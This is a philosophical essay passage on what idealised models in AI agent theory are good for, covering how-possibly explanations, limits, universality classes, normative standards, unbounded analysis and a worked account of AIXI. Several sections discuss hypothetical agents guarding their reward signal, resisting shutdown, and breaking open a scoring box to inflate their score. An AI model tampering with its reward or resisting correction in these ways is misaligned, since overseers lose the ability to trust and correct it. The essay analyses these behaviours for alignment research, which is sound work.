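After writing down her target, scope and conditional, a theorist still has to decide what the model is for. She might use the hundred-day agent to show that a machine could come to guard its reward without any instinct for survival, to forecast that most capable machines will guard theirs, or to advise an engineer on how a good planner ought to weigh a small sacrifice against a long run of rewards. The arithmetic is the same for all three uses, but the forecast needs evidence about machines, which the demonstration does not. The advice could be good even if no machine ever followed it.

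People use false models in science and philosophy for at least five purposes: to show how something is possible, to set a limit, to explain a pattern that very different systems share, to set a standard of good reasoning, and to make a vague concept precise. One model can serve several of these purposes, so it is easy to justify it for one and then rely on it for another.

### Showing how something is possible

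A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, not necessarily how it does. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, writes such explanations in the form "it is possible that p because q, given initial conditions c". Removing "it is possible that" turns this into a how-actually explanation, which is what most people mean by an explanation.

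The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a famous example. Counters of two colours sit on a board with some empty squares. A counter stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours share its colour, and otherwise it moves. This preference is mild, since a counter will stay even when most of its neighbours are the other colour. Yet after enough moves the counters usually end up in large blocks of a single colour. Here p is segregation and q is the mild preference. Schelling did not show that any particular city became segregated in this way, because discriminatory laws and lending can have the same result.

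Šešelja's main example is closer to agent theory. Kevin Zollman modelled a community of scientists who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose between two rival theories, one of which succeeds more often when tested. Each scientist starts with a random opinion and works only on the theory she currently thinks better. She learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Communities in which everyone hears from everyone were more likely to settle on the worse theory than rings in which each scientist hears only from her two neighbours.

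Suppose the better theory succeeds in 60 per cent of trials and its rival in 50 per cent. Ten trials of the better theory will produce four or fewer successes about one time in six. If everybody hears of such a run early on, they may all give the theory up, and then nobody produces the results that would restore its reputation. In a ring, only two colleagues hear of the run, and scientists further away go on testing the theory. A group of good reasoners can therefore reach the wrong conclusion because they share their results too quickly.

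Šešelja calls an explanation like this "epistemically opaque" when the modeller first proposes it, because nobody yet knows which conditions c it needs. Zollman himself found one condition, which is that the scientists don't start with extreme opinions. If they do, the fully connected community does better than the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues later found that his result holds in only a small part of the relevant parameter range, and related studies suggest that it mainly concerns difficult inquiries. Once people can state the conditions, they have what Šešelja calls a causal how-possibly explanation, even if they don't know whether any real community meets those conditions. They can't say that a particular community went wrong in this way until they know that it met them.

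A how-possibly explanation fails if q does not produce p even in the model. This is a risk with computer simulations, and researchers found an error in the code of another well-known model of scientific communities, by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon. The explanation also fails if some other assumption is producing p, or if the modeller claimed more than a logical possibility and nothing outside the model could satisfy c. Pointing out that real scientists don't behave like Zollman's is not an objection, because the explanation does not include the claim that they do.

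### Whether possibilities teach anything about the world

Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn about the world from a model with no established link to it. Till Grüne-Yanoff thinks they can. He calls such models minimal, meaning that they neither resemble the real world nor obey the regularities that scientists accept. In his view, people learn from a model if building and analysing it changes their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Economists often judge models by their credibility, and they treat what happens in a model they find credible as a relevant possibility. This can change their confidence in claims about what must or cannot happen. For example, someone who was sure that segregation requires strong prejudice should be less sure after seeing it arise from mild preferences in Schelling's model.

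Fumagalli takes the opposite view in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) and, at greater length, in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016). He complains that defenders of minimal models never explain which features of the models are supposed to produce the learning. He argues that nobody can learn about a real target from a minimal model without adding information or assumptions about that target. On this view, we learn nothing about Chicago from Schelling's board until somebody adds that people in Chicago care who their neighbours are and can afford to move. Casini, in *Not-so-minimal Models*, takes a position between the two. He thinks that a model lacking some of the usual links to the world can still explain real economic events if it is externally valid, meaning that its results carry over to real cases. He supports this with two simulations of how traders set asset prices.

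Fumagalli seems right about most of what people want from such models, but what must be added to the model depends on the hypothesis. Schelling's board is enough to refute a critic who says that segregation without strong prejudice makes no sense, and no facts about cities are needed. If the critic says instead that no actual city became segregated that way, the board is only a reason to investigate. The same holds for machines. The hundred-day agent guards its signal without any wish to survive, but that is no reason to think that a real machine has a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of guarding its own.

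Grüne-Yanoff's appeal to credibility is also riskier in agent theory than in economics, because nobody has the experience of superintelligent machines that economists have of buyers and sellers. A theorist may find a model of such a machine credible only because the machine in it behaves like an ambitious human.

### Setting a limit

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that turns heat into work without friction or any other waste. It would have to run infinitely slowly, so it would be useless in a factory. But its efficiency, 1 − Tc/Th, is the upper limit for every engine that takes in heat at temperature Th and gives off heat at a lower temperature Tc, both measured in kelvins. An engine working between 500 K and 300 K can therefore turn at most 1 − 300/500 = 40 per cent of the heat it receives into work.

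The proof combines two engines. Suppose an inventor has an engine that takes 1,000 joules of heat from the hot side, turns 450 into work and gives off the other 550 on the cold side. Carnot's engine can run backwards as a refrigerator, using 400 joules of work to take 600 joules of heat from the cold side and deliver 1,000 to the hot side. If the inventor's engine drives the refrigerator, the hot side gets back all the heat it gave up, the cold side loses 50 joules, and 50 joules of work are left over. Together, the two engines have turned heat from a single cold body entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. The argument doesn't depend on how the inventor's engine works, so it also covers engines that nobody has thought of yet.

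An agent choosing between the bus and walking in the commuter's place, without learning anything about the traffic, cannot average more than the −0.5 expected from the bus, however intelligent it is. An agent that knew the traffic in advance would walk on bad days and ride on good ones, for an average of (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × 1) = 0. Better forecasting can therefore never be worth more than half a unit a day to anyone with these options. Results like this appeal to theorists of advanced AI because they can be applied to a superintelligent machine without knowing how it thinks, just as we can be confident that no machine will ever beat a careful person at noughts and crosses.

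To establish that a limit applies to a system, one must prove that nothing in a certain class can do better and give evidence that the system belongs to that class. People more often go wrong on whether the system belongs. A fuel cell makes electricity from a chemical reaction without first turning the energy into heat, so Carnot's limit does not apply to it. Similarly, a commuter with a bicycle may beat the average of 0, because he has an option that the table leaves out. If even one system in the class did better, the limit would be wrong.

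A limit also can't be used to predict how close anything will come to it. An engineer who treats a limit of 40 per cent as a forecast will overestimate the efficiency of almost every engine she builds. Similarly, a proof that no agent could plan better than an ideal one can't be used to predict whether next year's machines will plan well or badly.

### Explaining a pattern whose details do not matter

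Water and oil consist of different molecules, but when either flows smoothly through a pipe, it moves fastest in the middle and slowest at the wall, and its speeds across the pipe trace a parabola. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask how a very crude model can help explain a pattern like this. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model in which particles hop along the lines of a hexagonal grid and follow simple rules when they meet. Real molecules don't move on a grid, but averaging the particles' movements over large patches of the grid produces the same parabola.

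Many philosophers would say the lattice gas explains the flow because it has the relevant features in common with real fluids. Batterman and Rice think this leaves out the important part, which is showing that the other features make no difference. To show this, physicists consider a large space of possible systems, including real fluids and the lattice gas. They repeatedly apply a transformation that replaces each small group of neighbouring parts with an average, so the small-scale details gradually disappear. Some very different systems end up at the same fixed point, a description that further averaging leaves unchanged.

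Systems that arrive at the same fixed point form a universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines this as a set of systems that will behave similarly even if they differ drastically in their physical features, and it includes systems that are possible but do not exist. The procedure also shows which features the members need. For fluids, the parts must interact only with nearby parts, certain quantities must be conserved, and the system must have certain symmetries.

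Coins and dice are a simpler example of the same thing. We can toss a coin many times, scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails, then replace each pair of scores with their sum divided by √2, which keeps the spread the same. This gives three possible values instead of two, and the middle one is the most common. As we repeat the replacement, the distribution gets closer to the bell curve. Dice, centred on zero and scaled to the same spread, approach the same curve, so the number of sides makes no difference in the end. Independent throws and a finite spread do matter, and some distributions with an infinite spread never approach the bell curve.

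Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, if the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, but scientists don't explain simple models by pointing to messy real systems. Second, belonging to the class is itself a feature the model and the fluid share, so Batterman and Rice may be giving the kind of account they reject. Third, Lange denies that an explanation of the flow has to cover everything Batterman and Rice demand. He argues that if a symmetry explains the flow, it does so even when nobody can say why the symmetry holds.

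McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, defends Batterman and Rice against all three. He thinks Lange has misunderstood what they want to explain, which is the pattern across many systems and not the behaviour of one fluid. The mathematical demonstration explains the pattern, so nobody has to say whether the lattice gas explains the water or the other way round. McKenna also thinks the further questions need answers. Until somebody has shown why the details don't matter, the match between the lattice gas and water could be a coincidence, and an engineer wouldn't know how far to rely on it.

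This is a good answer to the first and third objections. The second may be partly a dispute about words, and it makes little practical difference to someone building a model. She has to show that her model and the real system both belong to the class, whether or not she calls membership a common feature. Her explanation fails if a detail she dismissed turns out to matter. The parabola is wrong for toothpaste, for example, because toothpaste moves down its tube largely as a solid plug.

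Grüne-Yanoff calls a model "minimal" when it has no established link to the world. Batterman and Rice use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for models that explain only because somebody has established that link.

### Whether capable agents form such a class

Many claims in agent foundations would make most sense as explanations of this kind. When Soares and Fallenstein argue that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, they imply that the details of the goal don't matter. If that were true of capable agents in general, an expected-utility maximiser could stand in for all of them, as the lattice gas stands in for water and oil.

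We can try this on a small scale with the hundred-day agent, which guards its signal when p × (N − 1) is greater than 1. That condition doesn't depend on what the agent earns, so it would guard in the same circumstances whether it collected money or stamps. Now suppose the agent is impatient and values each day's reward at 95 per cent of the previous day's. Guarding is then worthwhile only if p × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) is greater than 1, with one term in the bracket for each remaining day. Even with infinitely many days, the bracket adds up to only 19. If p is 5 per cent, the left-hand side never exceeds 0.95, and the agent will not guard however long it has to run. If the agent instead values each day's reward at 99 per cent of the previous day's, with the same p and a hundred days, the left-hand side is about 3.1 and it guards. Within this family of agents, whether an agent guards can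 therefore depend on its patience but not on the content of its goal.

This is a long way from showing that real machines belong together. Every agent in the family adds up its rewards and picks the largest total, so we have varied the goal and the patience while leaving the method of choice alone. The physicists' space of systems included fluids that share almost no small-scale details with the lattice gas. To show something similar for capable agents, a theorist would need to:

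- define the behaviour she wants to explain, such as resisting shutdown, so that people can recognise it in a neural network, a planning program and a company alike;
- describe a space of systems that includes agents with quite different methods of choosing;
- find a procedure that removes the differences between them without removing the behaviour;
- show that real machines and the ideal agent end up in the same place, and say which features put them there.

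The theorist can't define the class as whatever scores well on difficult tasks, because two machines can score equally well and still differ in the behaviour she cares about. This can happen, for example, when only one of them represents the possibility of somebody disconnecting its signal.

Researchers have tried to extend the method beyond physics. In *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, Casini and Dardashti consider simulated markets whose overall behaviour is not sensitive to the exact rules the simulated traders follow. They think this looks, at first sight, like the insensitivity to detail that physicists find near critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. They accept that Batterman and Rice's account seems to fit at least one such model, by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, but that model was inspired by the physics. Theorists of capable agents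 have no such physics to draw on, and the steps in the list above remain a research programme.

### The dispute over whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects a real division in the world and not just somebody's purposes. Gold is a standard example. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a plant counts as a weed only if gardeners don't want it. AI safety researchers disagree about whether agency is more like gold or weeds.

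Sceptics say that "agent" is a convenient summary. People's behaviour comes from many impulses, habits and rules of thumb, and calling people agents lets us predict what they do without tracking all of these. One sceptic compares agency to personal identity as Derek Parfit saw it. Parfit held that there is no deep fact about whether someone is the same person as before, only various facts about memory and character that normally go together. Similarly, when we ask whether a machine is an agent, we may be asking several questions about how it makes decisions, and the answers may not go together as they do in people. The sceptics worry that researchers who forget this may begin to treat the utility maximiser as the true form of agency, and every actual agent as an imperfect version that will improve towards it.

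Some defenders reply that a category is natural enough if it is useful in a successful science, and that agency passes this test as well as many biological categories do. Others point out that evolution favours creatures that sense their surroundings and act on them, and that training with rewards does something similar for machines, so we should expect agents to arise repeatedly. Several defenders also say that the sceptics' objections apply to utility maximisation, a theory of rational choice that one can give up without giving up agency. The sceptic who drew the comparison with Parfit largely accepts this, but suspects that people assume, without saying so, that agents will try to become rational.

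The two sides agree on more than they seem to, since these defenders do not claim that existing agents are utility maximisers. The idea of a universality class narrows the dispute further, because systems belong to such a class only with respect to a particular behaviour. Water and petrol flow through a pipe in similar ways, but only petrol ignites easily. Capable machines may likewise form a class in how they acquire resources but not in how they resist changes to their goals. A theorist who wants to explain one of these behaviours needs to establish only that the machines form a class for that behaviour. If she wants only to show that something is possible or to prove a limit, she can ignore the dispute.

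### Setting a standard of good reasoning

A normative model sets out how an agent ought to reason or choose, while a descriptive model sets out how some agents do. Bayes' rule is normative when a doctor uses it to interpret a test. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and that the test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't. Of 10,000 patients, 90 will have the disease and test positive, and 891 will test positive without having it. So a patient who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance (90/981) of being ill. Many people guess something closer to 90 per cent. Their guesses don't refute Bayes' rule, but they do show that it would predict people's answers badly.

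The expected-utility maximiser has both uses, and the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that shows the difference between them. The first choice is between a million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second.

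No expected-utility maximiser would do this. Give nothing a utility of 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of one and five million. Taking the certain million means that u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), so 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5). The second choice means that 0.10u(5) is greater than 0.11u(1), which contradicts this. The theory is therefore false as a description of these people. Counting how many people choose each option will not settle whether it is also false as a standard for how people should choose. Some of its defenders say that these people made a mistake, while Allais thought that the theory was wrong.

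A standard fails if an agent that follows it ends up worse off in its own judgement, or if no agent with limited time could follow it. A commuter who misses the bus while filling in his table has followed the wrong advice. Simon's criticism of economic man applies here too. But a standard does not fail just because nobody meets it, in the same way that a perfect exam score can be the right target even if no student has achieved it.

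### How a standard turns into a forecast

In AI safety, people often move from a standard to a forecast in three steps. First, an ideal agent would guard its reward signal. Second, advanced machines will reason better than people do, and so come closer to the ideal. Third, advanced machines will therefore guard their reward signals. The second step has to connect a claim about how to choose well to a claim about what machines will do, and it usually has the least support.

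The forecast depends on some process pushing machines towards the ideal in the respect that matters to its conclusion. Training with rewards is a serious candidate, because it favours programs that get more reward. Commercial pressure is another, because companies have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals well, such as running a business or trading shares, whatever AI safety researchers would prefer. But evolution and training both often produce solutions that are merely good enough, and they act only on what affects survival or the training score. For example, a program could learn to give the textbook answer to Allais's problem because its trainers graded that answer, yet plan by a quite different method.

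In chess, the standard turned out to be a fair guide to the future. Programmers kept the programs that won, and Shannon's ideal player is perfect at winning, so this selection moved programs toward the standard. This is harder to say of general agents, because the tasks that companies reward are only a sample of the situations in which an ideal agent is supposed to behave ideally.

Some researchers in agent foundations would rather do descriptive work from the start. They want to know which learning methods suit our world and how well these methods generalise to new problems, and they expect the answers to narrow down what intelligent machines can be like. This work could yield better-supported forecasts, but an engineer could not use it to judge whether a machine that behaves as forecast is reasoning well.

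### Making a vague concept precise

In 1948 Claude Shannon gave an exact meaning to "information". If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). A fair coin toss gives one bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47, because we can usually guess the result. The definition does not cover everything people mean by the word, since a page of random letters carries more information by this measure than a page of a novel. It was still very useful to engineers, who could calculate how much they could send down a telephone line.

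In the 1970s, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed doing something similar for agency. He imagined a series of creatures he called pirots. The simplest absorb energy without moving. Later ones have to shift their posture to get it, and still later ones have to search for it because it is not always available. At each stage, Grice would add only the capacities the creature needs to stay alive in its conditions. He would then compare the result with how we describe the minds of real creatures, and revise the design where the two did not match. A theorist who works this way can say exactly what a creature needs to count as an agent.

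A definition of this sort fails if it is too broad, too narrow or not useful. For example, if an agent is anything whose behaviour we can represent as maximising some utility function, then a stone is an agent, because we can choose a function that gives the highest value to whatever the stone does. Almost any behaviour fits this definition, so knowing that a machine is an agent in this sense doesn't help an engineer predict what it will do next.

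Precise concepts also change how people think. *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, by Pesonen, argues that this is the main value of simulations such as Zollman's, which modellers have neither calibrated nor tested against data. One of its examples is the Weisberg–Muldoon model, in which scientists explore a landscape where height stands for the importance of a discovery. They climb whichever slope they are on, so many get stuck on the lower of two hills. Some follow the tracks of others, while mavericks avoid those tracks. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that even a few mavericks greatly help the whole community. Pesonen thinks that people who work with the model acquire a useful mental picture, and he does not treat the conclusion about mavericks as a prediction about laboratories. People can use the picture without running the program, which helps them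 form hypotheses and explain them to others. A simpler model is better for this because more people can understand it.

Pesonen also warns that a successful model can come to dominate how a community thinks, and that theory and model may then reinforce each other without any data. Agent foundations runs this risk. A researcher who has worked with expected-utility maximisers for ten years will naturally ask what any new machine is maximising. The question is often useful, but her readiness to ask it is not evidence that the machine is maximising anything.

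The table sets out what each of the five jobs needs and how people tend to misuse it.

| Job | Support it needs | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Showing how something is possible | A check that the stated cause really produces the result in the model, and a statement of the conditions, so far as anyone knows them | Treating the possibility as likely, or as the way it actually happens |
| Setting a limit | A proof that nothing in a class can do better, and evidence that the real system belongs to the class | Expecting real systems to come close to the limit, or applying it to systems outside the class |
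| Explaining a shared pattern | A demonstration that the differences between the systems don't affect the pattern, and evidence that the real system is one of them | Assuming that details are irrelevant because the model leaves them out |
| Setting a standard of good reasoning | Reasons to think that agents who follow it do better by their own lights, and that they are able to follow it | Forecasting that capable machines will meet the standard |
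| Making a vague concept precise | Agreement with clear cases, and results or distinctions that people could not get from the vague concept | Taking the definition as evidence that real machines fit it |

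## Specifying an agent with unlimited computing power

Whatever a model is for, the theorist has to specify the agent exactly enough for other people to work out what it would do. Researchers in agent foundations often start by ignoring the limits on computing power. They ask what program they would write if they could run it on a computer of any size, then study on paper how that program would behave. This method is called unbounded analysis, and an article of the same name describes it. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem given enough computing power, and a bounded solution is one that works on a computer people could build.

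Unlimited computing power is one of several idealisations that theorists use. They may also assume that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, that the world does not change while the agent thinks, or that a fixed boundary separates the agent from everything else, with sensory information as the only input and actions as the only output.

The main argument for the method is that someone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power doesn't yet understand what solving it involves. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program it. Two difficulties would remain even with a bigger computer. A brute-force search could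 find models of the world that predict what the computer observes, but each model would be an opaque block of code, with nothing to show where the carbon atoms are. And if the computer later discovered that atoms consist of smaller particles, it would have to find the diamond again in a new model.

### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In an 1836 essay in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside the chess-playing automaton that the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting in American cities. He argued partly from watching the automaton and partly from the general claim that chess, unlike calculation, is beyond any machine. He contrasted the automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and added that an opponent's free choices would upset even a mechanism whose own moves were fixed (reprinted in Pollin 1997, *April 1836 (Texts)*). He lacked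 the idea of a search tree, which lets a machine work out a reply to every move the opponent might make.

Poe also argued that a real chess machine would always win, because extending the principle that let it win one game would let it win them all. Since Maelzel's automaton sometimes lost, he concluded that it was not a machine. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calls this a non sequitur, because it is much easier to build a machine that wins occasionally than one that always wins. With unlimited computing power, though, Poe would be nearly right, since a search that finds the win in one position would find it in every position that has one. So Poe made two mistakes. He had no method that would solve chess given unlimited computing power, and he expected a real machine to play like an ideal one.

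Shannon's solution for unlimited computing power works backwards through the full tree of continuations, which is finite because the rules bring every game to an end. We mark each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. We then give each earlier position the highest value among the positions one move later if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between a position worth +1 and one worth −1, so the move is worth −1. After the second, both of Black's replies lead to 0, so White should play that move and can expect a draw.

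We can prove results from this specification without running the search. For example, Shannon considers a version of chess in which a player may pass, and proves that White can always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either.

Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. He said that a machine checking a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give more than 10^106. He therefore proposed that a practical program look only a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. It might score a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as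 1, with adjustments for factors such as mobility.

Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. By then programmers had needed several new ideas, including alpha–beta pruning, in which a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. Pruning saves a great deal of work and provably gives the same answer as the full search to the same depth. As this example shows, an unbounded solution can help programmers by defining what a shortcut has to preserve.

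A practical program also needs ideas that can't be learned by studying only the ideal player, who has no use for them. Shannon imagines two players with unlimited minds who look at the pieces for a moment, and then either they agree to a draw or one of them resigns. They never make mistakes, so they have no reason to prefer an easy win to a difficult one. A real player is much safer a queen ahead than a pawn ahead, and a program has to account for this even when both positions are theoretically won.

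### Whether a practical solution needs an ideal one first

The logic of the main argument is hard to dispute. Any program that solves a problem on a small computer would also solve it on a huge one, so someone who has no solution that works with unlimited computing power has none that works with limited power either. But this doesn't show that researchers should look for an unbounded solution first, and in some cases people have gone straight to a practical one.

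Shannon mentions two such cases. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo, a Spanish engineer, built a machine that could always checkmate a lone king with a king and a rook. It followed explicit rules for that ending, 36 years before Shannon described searching the whole tree. The other case is the game of Nim, in which players take turns to remove matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A perfect player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making all the counts even. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd count, so the winning move is to take two matches from the pile of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. In the 1930s engineers exhibited a machine that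 played this way, and to design it they needed to know what perfect play is but not how to search for it.

Commenters on Soares's post went further and suggested that assuming unlimited computing power can mislead researchers. Jacob Cannell compared machine learning with computer graphics, in which programmers use many approximations suited to particular cases and judge them by experiment. He argued that a theorist who imagines having a huge computer will be tempted to predict the world so far into the future that there are too many possibilities for her to say which outcomes are good. Children start with a small model of the world and develop their values along with it, so engineers might do better to start that way too.

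Another commenter made a similar point about diamond, arguing that the discovery that carbon is not a basic ingredient of the world is a puzzle only if the computer replaces its old model with a single true one. A machine with limited resources would keep several models and switch between them. Its designers would still need to make sure that "carbon" in one model matched the right arrangement of particles in another, but that is a different problem, and experiments with machine learning might be the best way to solve it.

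Soares replied that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, since a programmer can always leave it unused. He also denied that he was looking for exact answers. Expert systems in the 1970s reasoned from stored facts using many improvised rules, and he said their builders could have claimed that nothing better was possible. In his account, Judea Pearl and others then worked out the mathematics of probabilistic graphical models, which show how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and this made a whole class of improvised solutions obsolete. Cannell answered that graphical models quickly took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. He said handmade rules dominated vision, speech and robotics for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

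Soares's reply about unused computing power doesn't answer the objection, which was about where researchers focus. His example of graphical models is a better answer, because it shows that a general theory can improve practice in a field full of approximations. But Cannell's history suggests that people can make a lot of progress without such a theory.

The argument is more convincing about the need for understanding than about how to build capable machines. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) thought the fastest route to general AI was "probably some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He added that someone who needed guarantees about a system's behaviour would design it very differently. An engineer can train a neural network that solves a problem with limited computing power, and therefore also with unlimited power,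 without understanding the solution. So a working program does not prove that its builders understand the problem, although having no program, even for an infinite computer, is good evidence that researchers don't understand it.

### The definition of AIXI

AIXI is the best-known specification in agent theory of an agent with unlimited computing power. Its inventor, Hutter, explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that decision theory already tells an agent what to do if it knows the probability of each possible response from its environment. AIXI is meant for cases where the agent doesn't know these probabilities. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

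The agent and its environment take turns in a series of cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), also by Hutter, defines AIXI as the agent that in cycle k takes this action:

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

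The braces show what each operation ranges over.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k and m | The present cycle and the last cycle |
| aₖ | The agent's action in cycle k |
| oₖ and rₖ | The observation and the reward that the agent receives in cycle k |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the end |
| q | A program that might be producing the environment |
| U | A universal Turing machine, which is a simple idealised computer that can run any program |
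| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | If the agent takes these actions, program q produces exactly these observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of q, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ | Add up over everything in the braces |
| max and argmax | The highest value that any action in the braces can achieve, and the action that achieves it |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a given history, from the first cycle to the last. The bracket before it gives the reward the agent would collect from now on in that history. Multiplying the two and adding up the results over different histories gives an expected reward, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect which action is best.

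The agent learns by dropping from the sum any program that, given its past actions, would have produced different observations and rewards. Among the programs that remain, shorter ones get more weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting for predicting sequences, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes it. The weights depend partly on which universal machine the theorist chooses for U.

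The formula alternates between max and Σ because the agent controls its actions but not what it sees. It sums over the observations and rewards that might follow an action, and for each of them it takes the best action in the next cycle. A plan in this sense specifies what to do after each possible observation, rather than fixing a list of actions in advance.

### A choice between two environments

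Suppose the agent has one cycle left, in which it can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. One program is 10 bits long and the other is 12. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), so the shorter program counts four times as much. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

| Action | 10-bit environment (weight 0.8) | 12-bit environment (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
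|---|---|---|---|
| Press the left button | 1 | 0 | (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8 |
| Press the right button | 0 | 10 | (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) = 2 |

AIXI presses the right button, although it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing. Its preference for simple programs affects only what it believes, and doesn't make it act as if the simplest program were correct.

Now suppose two cycles are left. If the agent presses the right button and gets nothing, it knows it is in the 10-bit environment, so it presses left next time and earns 1. If it gets 10, it presses right again. This plan is worth (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 20) = 4.8. Pressing right twice regardless would be worth only 0.2 × 20 = 4, and no other fixed pair of actions does better. The agent therefore gains 0.8 by being able to learn, and the formula includes this gain without a separate rule for learning.

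### Why no computer can run AIXI

A real AIXI would have to consider every program consistent with its past. This is incomputable mainly because some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Someone adding up the programs' weights would have no general way to know whether a program that had produced nothing for a million years was about to produce something. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* instead gives the infinite number of programs as the reason, but some infinite sums can be computed. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1.

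Even an ordinary computer of unlimited size could not run AIXI. Running it would take a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can compute things no Turing machine can. A theorist can get a computable version by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers, but there are still about 10^30 programs that are exactly 100 bits long. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all once.

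### What a complete definition made visible

Before AIXI, critics who said that a reward-seeking machine would be dangerous could expect its designer to reply that he had meant something else. Hutter's definition of AIXI was too precise to allow that reply. According to *unbounded analysis*, AIXI was a turning point for alignment theory because people could point to a fully specified agent and say what was wrong with it.

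One thing they pointed to was the reward signal. Soares imagines a box that shows a program a picture, asks questions about it, and scores the answers. He says the box has to be indestructible. A brute-force program treats each hypothesis about the box as opaque code and uses it only to predict the score, so how the score arises makes no difference to its choices. Suppose the box asks 100 questions, with one point for each correct answer, and the program can get 90 of them right. If it used the first five questions to break the box open and then fixed the score at one point a question, it would get 95. The formula for AIXI likewise contains only rewards and the weights of programs, with no term for what the person who set up the rewards wanted. This makes one worry about reward-seeking machines precise, though whether it should affect policy is a separate matter.

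The other problem is that the formula separates the agent from the world. Every program q takes the agent's actions as input and sends back observations and rewards. The agent's own calculation isn't part of any environment it considers, and couldn't be, because all those environments are computable and AIXI is not. The formula also uses the best available action in every cycle up to m, so the agent assumes that it will keep choosing perfectly whatever happens.

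A human who is offered a drug can foresee that she will make worse decisions after taking it. AIXI can't represent this, and for the same reason it can't represent an anvil falling on the computer that chooses its actions. It can consider a program that stops sending observations, which drops out of the sum, or one that sends no reward after a certain action, but neither program represents damage to AIXI itself. If AIXI has never seen an anvil hit a computer like its own, it may have little reason to avoid one.

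Theorists have proved that AIXI is incomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also reports a proof that AIXI maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, using Solomonoff's weights. Hutter and Shane Legg based a measure of intelligence on this average, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. The result is unsurprising, because an agent that always picks the action with the best average will have the best average. It doesn't follow that AIXI would do well in any particular environment.

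The broader claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible rests on argument rather than proof. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* offers "various arguments" for it and defines an ordering of agents to make it precise. In 2009 Hutter wrote only that the claim was likely to be true, and that AIXI would be a universal model of an optimal agent if the theorems about prediction and about decisions carried over to the combination of the two. His claim to have a complete theory of AI is best read as meaning that AIXI's definition has no gaps.

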